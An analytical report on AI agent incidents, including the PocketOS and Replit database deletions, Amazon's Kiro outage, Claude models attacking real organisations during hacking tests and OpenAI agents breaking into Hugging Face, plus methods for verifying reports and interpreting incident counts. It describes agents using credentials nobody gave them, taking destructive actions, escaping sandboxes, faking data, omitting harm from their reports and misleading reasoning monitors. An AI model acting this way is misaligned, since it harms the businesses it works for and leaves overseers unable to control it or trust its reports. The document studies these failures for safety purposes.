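Knowing that tighter access controls would have prevented an incident doesn't settle what caused it. The agent's behaviour is still one of the causes, just as a burglar still causes a theft that a better lock would have prevented. A company can change its access controls today but can't retrain another company's model, which is a strong reason to start with access when deciding what to fix.

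### The argument that agents add something new

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Ordinary protections assume that whoever uses a key received it for a purpose and knows what it does.
2. Agents sometimes find access that nobody gave them and choose to use it.
3. They do this during routine work, without an attacker or any ill will, so defences against criminals and disloyal staff may miss it.
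4. They do it often enough to turn a forgotten key from a small risk into a serious one.

If all four hold, a company that has had a few poorly secured access keys for years without harm can't assume it will stay safe once it starts using agents.

Abdelwahab supports the claim about ordinary protections, although Railway's main defence was that it had treated the agent's request like any other. He writes that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He adds that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, instead of stopping to ask for help as a person who noticed it usually would. These are generalisations from a company with a reason to blame the agent, but they match the attempted repairs that other users have reported.

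The PocketOS token is the clearest case of an agent using access that nobody gave it. Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour when they rebuilt the Australian Medicare incident offline. Five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. The Medicare case is less clear because giving an agent a logged-in browser arguably gives it the login too. That argument is much weaker for PocketOS, where the token was in a file unrelated to the task.

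Another objection is that employees also borrow colleagues' passwords and get around access rules when they are in a hurry. But an employee who borrows a password usually knows whose it is and can expect trouble if something goes wrong. An agent faces no such consequences and may not know what a credential gives it access to.

The argument also doesn't cover the Replit and Grigorev incidents, in which the agents used access that their users had given them. Its claim about frequency is the weakest, because nobody knows how often, in ordinary use, agents use access keys they happen to find. Anthropic's sandbox tests suggest that the problem may be shrinking. But if the latest models' rate of about 3% carried over to real work, a company that runs thousands of agent sessions a week would still have many cases.

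Both arguments lead to much the same repairs. The second gives a company more reason to make them soon.

### Amazon and the deleted environment

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four people familiar with the matter gave this account. Amazon had also written an internal post-mortem.

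Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption was limited to one of 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon said no customers had asked about it.

Amazon doesn't address in its reply whether Kiro deleted the environment. If it did, the role's permissions and the agent's behaviour were both causes. With the right permissions, Kiro couldn't have deleted anything important, and a more cautious agent would have left the environment alone even with the wrong permissions. Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* repeats Amazon's explanation that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the employee involved had "broader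 permissions". This explains how the deletion could go ahead, but not why the agent proposed it.

The case fits the ordinary-failure argument quite well. Somebody had given Kiro too much access by mistake, so the agent didn't need to get more. An engineer might have chosen a gentler repair than deleting a whole environment, which would count against that argument, but Amazon hasn't said what Kiro was trying to fix. According to the technology news site GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve issues without intervention. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production. That would help against both a badly configured role and a bad plan from an agent, so we can't tell from it which one Amazon privately blames.

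Amazon and its engineers both had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells agentic tools. Gizmodo reports that the company had pushed its engineers to use Kiro when they would have preferred tools like Claude, and some of them may have been pleased to see Kiro blamed.

Amazon also worded its response to a second incident carefully. It called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The event was real, though the Financial Times may have placed it in the wrong part of the company.

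### A lost television season and a week of outages

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, but editors had to recut the season, and TV4 moved the premiere from November into 2027.

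Amazon's explanation of "user error" is compatible with an agent doing the deleting, but TV4's explanation of "human error" is that no AI was involved. If that is right, removing the agent would not have saved the season. The failed backup does pass the test, since a working copy would have saved the edit. TV4's statement is not independent proof, but human error and a failed backup would be a rather embarrassing excuse to invent, and Wang and colleagues also class the original report as contradicted.

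The first version spread anyway. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) at least attributed the claim in its headline. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation under the headline, but then stated in its opening paragraph that an AI agent had deleted the season.

A month later, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that officials and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. The outages drew attention to AI, but Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

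AI may still have played an indirect part in one of them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If so, AI was a cause by the strict test, because there would have been no rush without the discoveries. But no agent is known to have acted on the agency's systems, and neither argument about agents applies to the outage. Leaving the known flaws unpatched might also have been worse. Counting this outage as an AI failure would mean counting many others too.

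### Anthropic's changed diagnosis

After Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking tests, Anthropic had to work out how much the models were to blame. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated.

By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its list of causes: recklessness and motivated reasoning, which meant reading the evidence in whatever way allowed them to carry on. Anthropic also accepted that its test had made matters worse by telling the models they had no internet access. In September, it withdrew its July claims about the models' beliefs and called the behaviour misaligned.

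Much of the evidence for the change came from Anthropic's replays of the recorded runs. The replays used the same test as the PocketOS table, but with actual results instead of guesses. If a false belief had been the whole problem, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have stopped the models.

Evidence that its target might be real mostly didn't change what Claude Mythos 5 did. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing its harmful package, realistic evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told its replies would stay private (27% of replies, compared with 13% otherwise). The July view still has some support, because an outright statement did stop the real upload.

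Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It had already identified the company as real, and it mostly held back only when shown that it lacked permission. The July explanation fits the internal research model best. That model backed off every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, but never when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one.

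Anthropic also replayed the same recorded situations with different models, and the choice of model changed the results. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. Newer models did not always hold back more often, though. In the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. These replays covered only one turn, and the substituted models inherited another model's earlier actions, so the results can't show how a model would behave over a whole run.

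Even when the model is blamed for an incident, its behaviour depends on decisions people made about its training and release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that dropping the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of them had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

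In another experiment, Anthropic changed the training in the opposite direction by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never attacked. This is good evidence that training on cheatable tasks can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it did so in the real incidents. Anthropic says it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

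The set-up error still counts as a cause. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. But Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where the internet access was deliberate, so fixing the set-up would not have removed the model's tendency to take such actions.

Anthropic bears much of the fault under either diagnosis. It relied largely on one layer of defence, wrote instructions that didn't say which systems were off limits, and chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. Irregular, which supplied the environments, shares the fault for the connection. The July explanation was more comfortable for Anthropic because a company can fix a configuration much faster than a model's behaviour. Anthropic gave up that explanation after running the tests, which is a reason to take the September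 findings seriously.

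## Checking whether a report is true

Anthropic could revise its diagnosis because it had a recording of every run. Most people who hear about an incident have only a post on X, a few news stories and perhaps a statement from a company with a commercial interest in defending its product.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Wang and colleagues ranked the evidence for each incident when choosing which ones to study. They put an organisation's own post-mortem first (its written account of what happened and what it changed), followed by a vendor's confirmation, an official security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, and the victim's account. A news story with no other supporting evidence came last. The table follows roughly the same order, strongest first, and adds outside investigations and logs.

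| Evidence | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigation | Finding out what the agent did without relying on either side's word | The company usually controls what investigators can see |
| Post-mortem | The order of events and the likely causes | The writer may be at fault, and the first version may be wrong |
| Vendor's confirmation | Whether the event happened on the vendor's systems | It's often short and may skip the awkward parts |
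| Victim's logs | The exact commands and times | The victim chooses which ones to publish |
| Victim's social media post | Early details from someone who was there | The victim may be angry and in a hurry |
| News story that retells a post | Learning that the case exists | It adds no evidence, and the outlet may never update it |

A news story should rank higher when the reporter has independent sources, as The Information did when it saw Meta's incident report. But a dozen stories based on Crane's post count as only one piece of evidence.

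The best source also depends on the question. Railway could confirm the deletion at PocketOS, but the Cursor session log would be the best evidence of what the agent did beforehand.

A vendor's first answer about whether lost data can be recovered may be wrong, even if the vendor is honest. A Railway employee told antjanlaban, the customer who deleted a volume on 13 April, that deletions through the API were permanent. Less than two weeks later, Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion.

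Outside investigations of agent incidents are rare. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the messages and transcripts of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Wang and colleagues, METR found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared board, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its own servers, but METR still depended on OpenAI for the records.

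### How the PocketOS story changed in the retelling

Crane's account dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. He wrote on a Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and that 23 April was the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* says Crane made his claim on the Friday, which is a day too early. Both articles probably confused the day of the deletion with the day of the post.

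Accounts of the key also differ. Crane described a token he had created to manage web domains. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) calls it a "long-lived account-scoped token" that the agent found on a developer's machine. These descriptions are consistent, since Crane was explaining what the token was for and Railway was explaining what it could do. But Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an AWS key, which doesn't give access to Railway's volumes. A Railway customer who relied on this version might check the wrong account for dangerous keys.

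Other accounts got the companies and products wrong. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that Anthropic operates Cursor, which belongs to a separate company, Anysphere. Cape Argus (2026) reported that PocketOS used Cursor to help book cars, although Cursor is a tool for writing code. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the agent had deleted "production code" and, a paragraph later, that it had deleted the database. The OECD monitor's machine-written entry files the case under real estate, presumably because the software matched "rental" to property.

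Most of these errors do little harm, but one affects the judgment of who was at fault. The rule that the agent quoted forbade destructive "git commands". Cyber Security News reported it as a ban on all destructive or irreversible commands without the user's approval. Leaving out the word "git" makes the rule cover the deletion, which the quoted rule did not literally do.

The biggest change was that Railway recovered the data. Early stories called it lost, which was a fair summary of what Crane knew that weekend. Tom's Hardware published a second story when the data was recovered, and the AI Incident Database mentions the recovery. The OECD entry lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the recovery. The 30-hour figure seems to come from Crane's post, where it is how long he had been waiting for an answer from Railway.

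The monitor's entry on Replit contains a worse error. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his database with Replit's rollback feature. Anyone counting permanent losses from these entries would include two databases whose owners got their data back.

### What an agent's confession is worth

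Crane said in the title that the agent had confessed in writing, and several outlets quoted the agent's statement "I violated every principle I was given" in their headlines. PC Gamer concluded that the AI "knew" it was going against its guidelines.

The agent wrote its confession after the deletion, when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. The model's input would have included the earlier session, with its rules, commands and results, so it could describe which command it had run. But it had no record of why it chose that command, apart from any reasoning it had written down at the time. It wrote a new explanation that fitted the record and the question, much as another engineer might guess at the reasons from the same log.

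Some of the confession can be checked. PocketOS can check its settings for a rule against guessing, and the log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. But there is no way to verify that the agent really "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. If it did, PC Gamer's reading is also too strong, because the agent would not have known it was deleting live data.

The Replit agent shows why such statements need checking. Lemkin said it had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports about its tests. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, and according to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought it had either made up its answer or not known about the feature.

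In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin also said that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". This admission doesn't settle whether it did, because the agent had already given false answers and Lemkin had pressed it hard. The Register reported that he asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, and Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* says he also asked it to write an apology to Replit's support team. A model told to apologise for lying will probably do so whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

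Agents also leave harm out of their reports when nobody accuses them. In rebuilt incidents where agents had caused harm, Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. They therefore used code to inspect the files and databases after each session and ignored the agent's account.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it questioned Claude Mythos 5 at different points in its recorded attack. Once, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 to 2%. Across all the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm and was then asked this question, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

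Anthropic still trusts models' written reasoning and answers more than its newer methods of reading their internal activity, because researchers have more experience interpreting text. That is reasonable when researchers can ask the same question many times, vary the wording, and compare the answers with what the model wrote before it acted. A single confession to an angry customer is much weaker evidence, and the owner can best use it to decide which commands to look for in the logs.

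### Checking 253 reports

ROGUE-AI, a system by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), is the largest attempt so far to check such reports by recreating the incidents. AI agents do most of the work, with models from different companies checking each other's results, and a person decides the cases they can't resolve.

The checking agent first compared each of 253 incident records with the most detailed source it could open. It confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources, including the report about the Swedish television season. The remaining 7 stayed unconfirmed.

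About 30% of the records therefore contained an error, but fewer than 1% were contradicted. This suggests readers can usually trust the basic event more than the details. However, "confirmed" means only that the record matched the best available source. If that source was the victim's own post, a confirmed record repeats the victim's story correctly, but the story could still be wrong.

Of the confirmed incidents, 199 qualified for rebuilding because the agent chose the action that caused the harm and reproducing it didn't require training a model. News stories were the only source for just 29 of these.

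### The matched control and the Replit rebuild

Even if an incident happened as reported, the supposed cause might be wrong. Wang and colleagues test it with an experiment. They build an offline copy of the situation that includes the hazard, the feature of the environment that supposedly led to the harm. They also build a matched control, a copy that lacks only the hazard. They then run the same model several times in each and compare how often it causes harm:

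τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here M is the model, h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The first term is the chance of harm with the hazard and the second is the chance without it. The "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves. This matters because companies that share a database between testing and live use may be careless in other ways, so comparing real companies could lead us to blame the database for harm that had another cause.

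In the Replit rebuild, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. According to the project's README file, testing and production share a database. The tests begin by recreating a table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so running them does no damage.

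The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. By the formula, sharing the database raised the chance of losing the records by about 50 percentage points (0.5 − 0).

This average combines very different results across models. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 6 sessions, or in 60 more that Wang and colleagues ran later. GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in 1 of 3. Most of the wipes must therefore have come from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harness may also have mattered. When Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-sol ran in Codex, both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither wiped anything in three sessions.

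The rebuild shows that a shared database is enough to make some agents destroy live records while doing ordinary work, but it doesn't prove that Lemkin's agent did so in the same way. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned empty results. The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit couldn't guarantee to run a test without deleting a database, which gives some support to the tests as a possible cause.

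Wang and colleagues had no access to logs from Replit or any other company. They used a neutral default wherever public sources left out a detail, such as the model or its instructions. Any of the missing details could have affected what the original agent did.

### What the rebuilds found

ROGUE-AI produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents, and five current models ran each version of a rebuild three times. Control versions kept the same task but removed the hazard. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and 1 of 549 without it (0.2%). Because the tasks were the same, this is strong evidence that the hazards made harm more likely.

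The paper's headline figure is that it reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the rebuilds. This combines quite different results:

| Result | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Current models caused harm, clearly more often than in the control | 32 |
| Current models caused harm, but too rarely to rule out chance | 23 |
| Current models caused harm, but there was no finished control | 2 |
| Only older or weaker models caused harm | 23 |
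| A model caused harm after changes to the rebuild | 16 |
| No model caused harm | 12 |

The 89% figure includes every row except the last. Current models caused harm in 57 (53%) of the original rebuilds, and the evidence for the supposed cause was statistically clear in 32 (30%).

The changes were often reasonable. Some agents had run out of turns before they reached the harmful step. Other rebuilds lacked a product feature the attack needed, such as a chat window that automatically loads images and so sends data to the attacker. But Wang and colleagues kept changing a rebuild until a model caused harm or they had no permitted changes left, which made a harmful result more likely. They made the same changes to the controls, so a change that made harm easier everywhere would have shown up in the controls too.

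The 12 failures include a version of the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club. This is a poor reason to doubt Grigorev, whose post-mortem is one of the most detailed public accounts of any incident. Wang and colleagues think most of the failures happened because reports leave out what led the agent to the harmful command. In Grigorev's case, the events leading to the command included a long cleanup and a conversation about what to delete.

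Rebuilding the same incident twice can also give different answers. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall rates of harm were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred in only 6 of the 11 incidents. Seven of the original rebuilds had controls that differed in more than the hazard. The combined results are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

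Researchers can also use the rebuilds to test why an agent acted, without asking the agent. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step, and had the same model choose again five times with one thing changed. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions. Most often, the task had asked for the harmful step (63 sessions) or the agent had never seen the hazard (53), with some sessions counted under both. In another 42, the agent had seen the hazard but kept acting.

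Incidents that depend on unusual systems are harder to rebuild. For the Hugging Face break-in, Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, in which agents began using a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They gave 70 agents separate workspaces and left 35 of them without a key they needed. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. They did not rebuild the escape from the sandbox, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

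A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63 rebuilds. This suggests some progress, but Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 other rebuilds, and nobody knows how the model would have acted in those.

### What no harm in 15 or 30 runs can rule out

An agent that makes a mistake in one of ten runs on average has about a 21% chance of completing 15 runs without one (0.9 to the power of 15) and about a 4% chance of completing 30. Fifteen runs without a mistake therefore don't rule out that error rate, but 30 make it unlikely.

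Wang and colleagues express this as an upper limit with 95% confidence, using a standard statistical method called the Wilson interval. When none of n runs causes harm, the limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84):

| Runs without harm | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 60 | 6% |

The 15 runs usually consist of three for each of five models, so they provide very little evidence about any single model. A model that caused harm in half of its runs would still have a one in eight chance of causing none in three runs.

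Even 60 runs can miss a mistake that matters to a large company. An agent that wipes a database once in 100 sessions has a better than even chance of completing 60 without wiping one. A company that ran 1,000 such sessions a week could expect about ten wiped databases. The limits also apply only to the rebuild and assume that the runs are independent. If the rebuild left out whatever caused the original agent's mistake, more runs would not help.

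### Incidents that nobody noticed

All these checks start with a report, so they can't find an incident that nobody reported. Even a company that searches its own records can miss one.

Anthropic's July search of its test runs relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that also showed internet access. The fourth incident was in that set, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

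Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but an easy one to pass, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The software might not have flagged an incident with different signs.

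An agent's claims can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's claim that everything was simulated led them to conclude that it was doing no real harm.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had also missed the break-ins, although Claude had got in through basic flaws such as weak passwords and pages that didn't require a login. The absence of a report from a company is therefore weak evidence that an agent never entered its systems.

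Preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to find the fourth incident. It found the case while gathering transcripts for METR's planned review of the first three, before METR received the records.

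## What the incident counts can and cannot show

If a company can miss a break-in while searching its own records, public lists of incidents must miss many more. Several groups keep such lists, and journalists often treat a rising total as evidence that agents are becoming more dangerous.

### Counts, shares and rates

A count is the number of incidents that somebody has collected. A share is the part of a collection that has some feature, such as the 62 of 72 harmful cases that had no attacker. A rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of chances for one to happen:

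failure rate = agent sessions that caused harm / all agent sessions

Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the rate of incidents per session. A hundred deleted databases would be a terrible record over 1,000 sessions but a very good one over 100 million. No company publishes a full count of its sessions, and nobody has a total for sessions that people run on their own computers with downloaded models.

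Hacking tests are one of the few areas with figures for both incidents and total runs. Anthropic's July search found attacks on real organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts, or about one in 12. The second rate is more than 1,900 times the first, probably in large part because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Neither rate would be a good guide to how often an agent causes incidents when editing spreadsheets.

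### How people build the collections

The AI Incident Database groups public reports of the same event into one numbered record, and by September 2026 its numbering had reached almost 1,700. It covers every kind of harm from AI, so growth in its total is weak evidence about agents. Record 1697, for example, has nothing to do with agents. It is about a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her romantic partners. MIT runs a tracker that adds labels for cause and severity to the same records, so the tracker's growth is not separate evidence.

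The OECD's monitor uses software to group and label news stories, and it includes hazards as well as incidents. This can produce strange entries. In August 2026 newspapers reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, had recorded more than 300 incidents in July. The monitor recorded the news of this total as another incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

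Kumar and colleagues were more careful with the Agent Incident Registry. They required a working link and a supporting quotation for every record, and two people checked each one. But they count a whole campaign as one record however many victims it has, so the screenshot leak that affected more than 300 organisations would probably count the same as one person's deleted inbox.

Al Hasan and Biswas collected users' complaints from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Most of the failures they confirmed came from a few tools, such as Claude Code. They attribute this to those tools' popularity and busy issue pages. The counts are therefore not a sound basis for ranking tools by safety.

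In *Scheming in the wild*, a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. One language model discarded irrelevant posts, and a second scored the rest out of nine. They kept posts that scored at least five, which requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert but doesn't require any harm. In one of their cases, the chatbot Grok spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits, but no one lost data and no system became less secure.

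The count also depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly five, so a cut-off of six would have left 182. The scoring itself seems reasonably reliable. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, report 188 cases in which an AI system caused harm without an attacker. They work for Cyera, a data-security company that stands to gain if readers adopt the kinds of controls they recommend. Their categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't say so. It also reports 65 deletions in the text but 69 in a chart. Its figures are therefore best treated as approximate.

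| Collection | Starting material | What remained | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 602 candidate records | 487 records | 2022 to September 2026 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 GitHub issues | 547 failures | Mostly 2025 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 3,391,950 posts on X | 698 incidents | October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 7,246 incident records | 188 cases | September 2023 to May 2026 |
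| Wang and colleagues | 253 reported incidents | 199 eligible for rebuilding | January 2025 to October 2026 |

Cyera's 188 cases are the 2.6% of 7,246 incident records that fitted a definition. Dividing the third column by the second therefore doesn't show how often agents fail.

The counts in the third column also can't be added to get a total, because the collections overlap. Halamish and Tokarev took records from the AI Incident Database and the OECD, and Shaffer Shane et al. and Wang et al. both include the DataTalks.Club deletion.

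The overlap between incident collections could be used to estimate the total number of incidents, much as biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The estimate would probably be too low, because famous cases appear in every collection and little-known ones appear in none. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point about their own duplicates, which can't show how many events never became public.

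### How the choice of records changes a share

The Agent Incident Registry classes 184 of its 487 records, or 38%, as realised harm. A reader could easily take this to mean that 38% of agent failures hurt somebody. But the figure depends heavily on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
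| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to the vendor or public by researchers | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm occurred in 179 of 202 records (89%) of field attacks and failures without an attacker, compared with 5 of 285 records (less than 2%) of disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share combines these two groups, so it depends on how many records of each type Kumar and colleagues happened to collect.

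If the registry included twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, and the same tiny proportion of them involved harm, it would contain 189 harmful records out of 772. The harmful share would fall from 38% to 24%, even though agents would be no safer.

A few prolific researchers can have the same effect. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of these involved realised harm. One security research website was the main source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding the records from that website raises the share to 31%, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues tested how much the share depends on these sources and found that it depends on them heavily. They don't offer 40% as a corrected figure.

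Greater autonomy may well cause more harm, but the registry can't show whether it does. Among the same 336 records, realised harm appears in 8% of those about assistants, 8% of those about systems where a person had to approve actions, 24% of those about partly autonomous systems and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. But records about fully autonomous systems come from real use much more often. In a separate check on the whole registry, Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of record types, and the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Even these adjusted figures are rough, because very few of the approval records come from real use.

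Al Hasan and Biswas draw too strong a conclusion from a similar comparison. Over 65% of the failures they studied happened during bug fixing or setup, and they conclude that letting an agent change a codebase "significantly increases the likelihood" of a serious failure. But they also acknowledge that they can't estimate the chance of failure for any task. If agents also spend that share of their time on bug fixing and setup, those tasks are no riskier than average. Their conclusion is still plausible for deletions, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them, but the 65% figure isn't good evidence for it.

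### Whether incidents are becoming more common

Wang and colleagues found 63 eligible incidents in all of 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. That is an increase from about 5 a month to about 14, or 2.6 times. Three things determine such a count:

reported incidents = sessions × chance of harm per session × chance that a harmful session ends up in the collection

A 2.6-fold increase in reported incidents could mean that agents became more or less likely to cause harm in each session, depending on how much the number of sessions grew. Assuming reporting stayed the same, the likelihood of harm per session would have risen by about 30% if the number of sessions doubled, but fallen by about 35% if it quadrupled.

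Reporting probably changed over time. Wang and colleagues date incidents by when someone first reported them, and in mid-2026 AI companies began searching their old records. Of the 199 eligible incidents, 30 took place in AI companies' own test environments, where outsiders often could not have discovered them. An increase in such disclosures raises the count, but it is a good sign of openness.

Press attention can't easily explain the whole increase, though. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. If journalists had become more interested in agents generally, both numbers should have grown by similar proportions. Journalists may have become more interested in rogue agents specifically, and the number of incidents with an attacker also depends on how many researchers are looking for flaws. The difference is still some evidence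 that the total number of accidents in real use rose, as we would expect, since more people gave agents access to real systems.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in attention to AI. They found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that their first filter flagged as possible scheming rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold. More complaining about AI therefore doesn't explain the rise in incidents by itself.

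This comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how much people use agents. The number of people running agents could have grown fivefold while negative posts about AI grew by a third, since most of those posts have nothing to do with agents. Users may also have become better at posting the screenshots that earn a high score. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use, changed behaviour and more attention to good evidence could each have contributed.

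Later figures from the Loss of Control Observatory got more alarming headlines. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. The Observatory's definition of an incident, as given by Eastern Eye, is nearly the same as the one in *Scheming in the wild*. If the methods are also similar, July's count was about level with the 319 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted in the 32 days to 12 March. The rise in July would then be a recovery from a low count in June, with no clear growth since March. The Hugging Face break-in, also in July, may have made users more likely to post about their own agents.

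The collections also differ on when the increase began. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January through November 2025 and a jump starting in December, which they attribute to companies adopting autonomous coding tools. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the volume of GitHub complaints roughly doubled in July 2025. It reached 182 category labels in August (one failure can have several), fell to 99 in October and rose to 179 in December. A real change in how often agents fail should appear in both collections at around the same time, so at least one of these jumps probably comes from how people reported or collected the cases.

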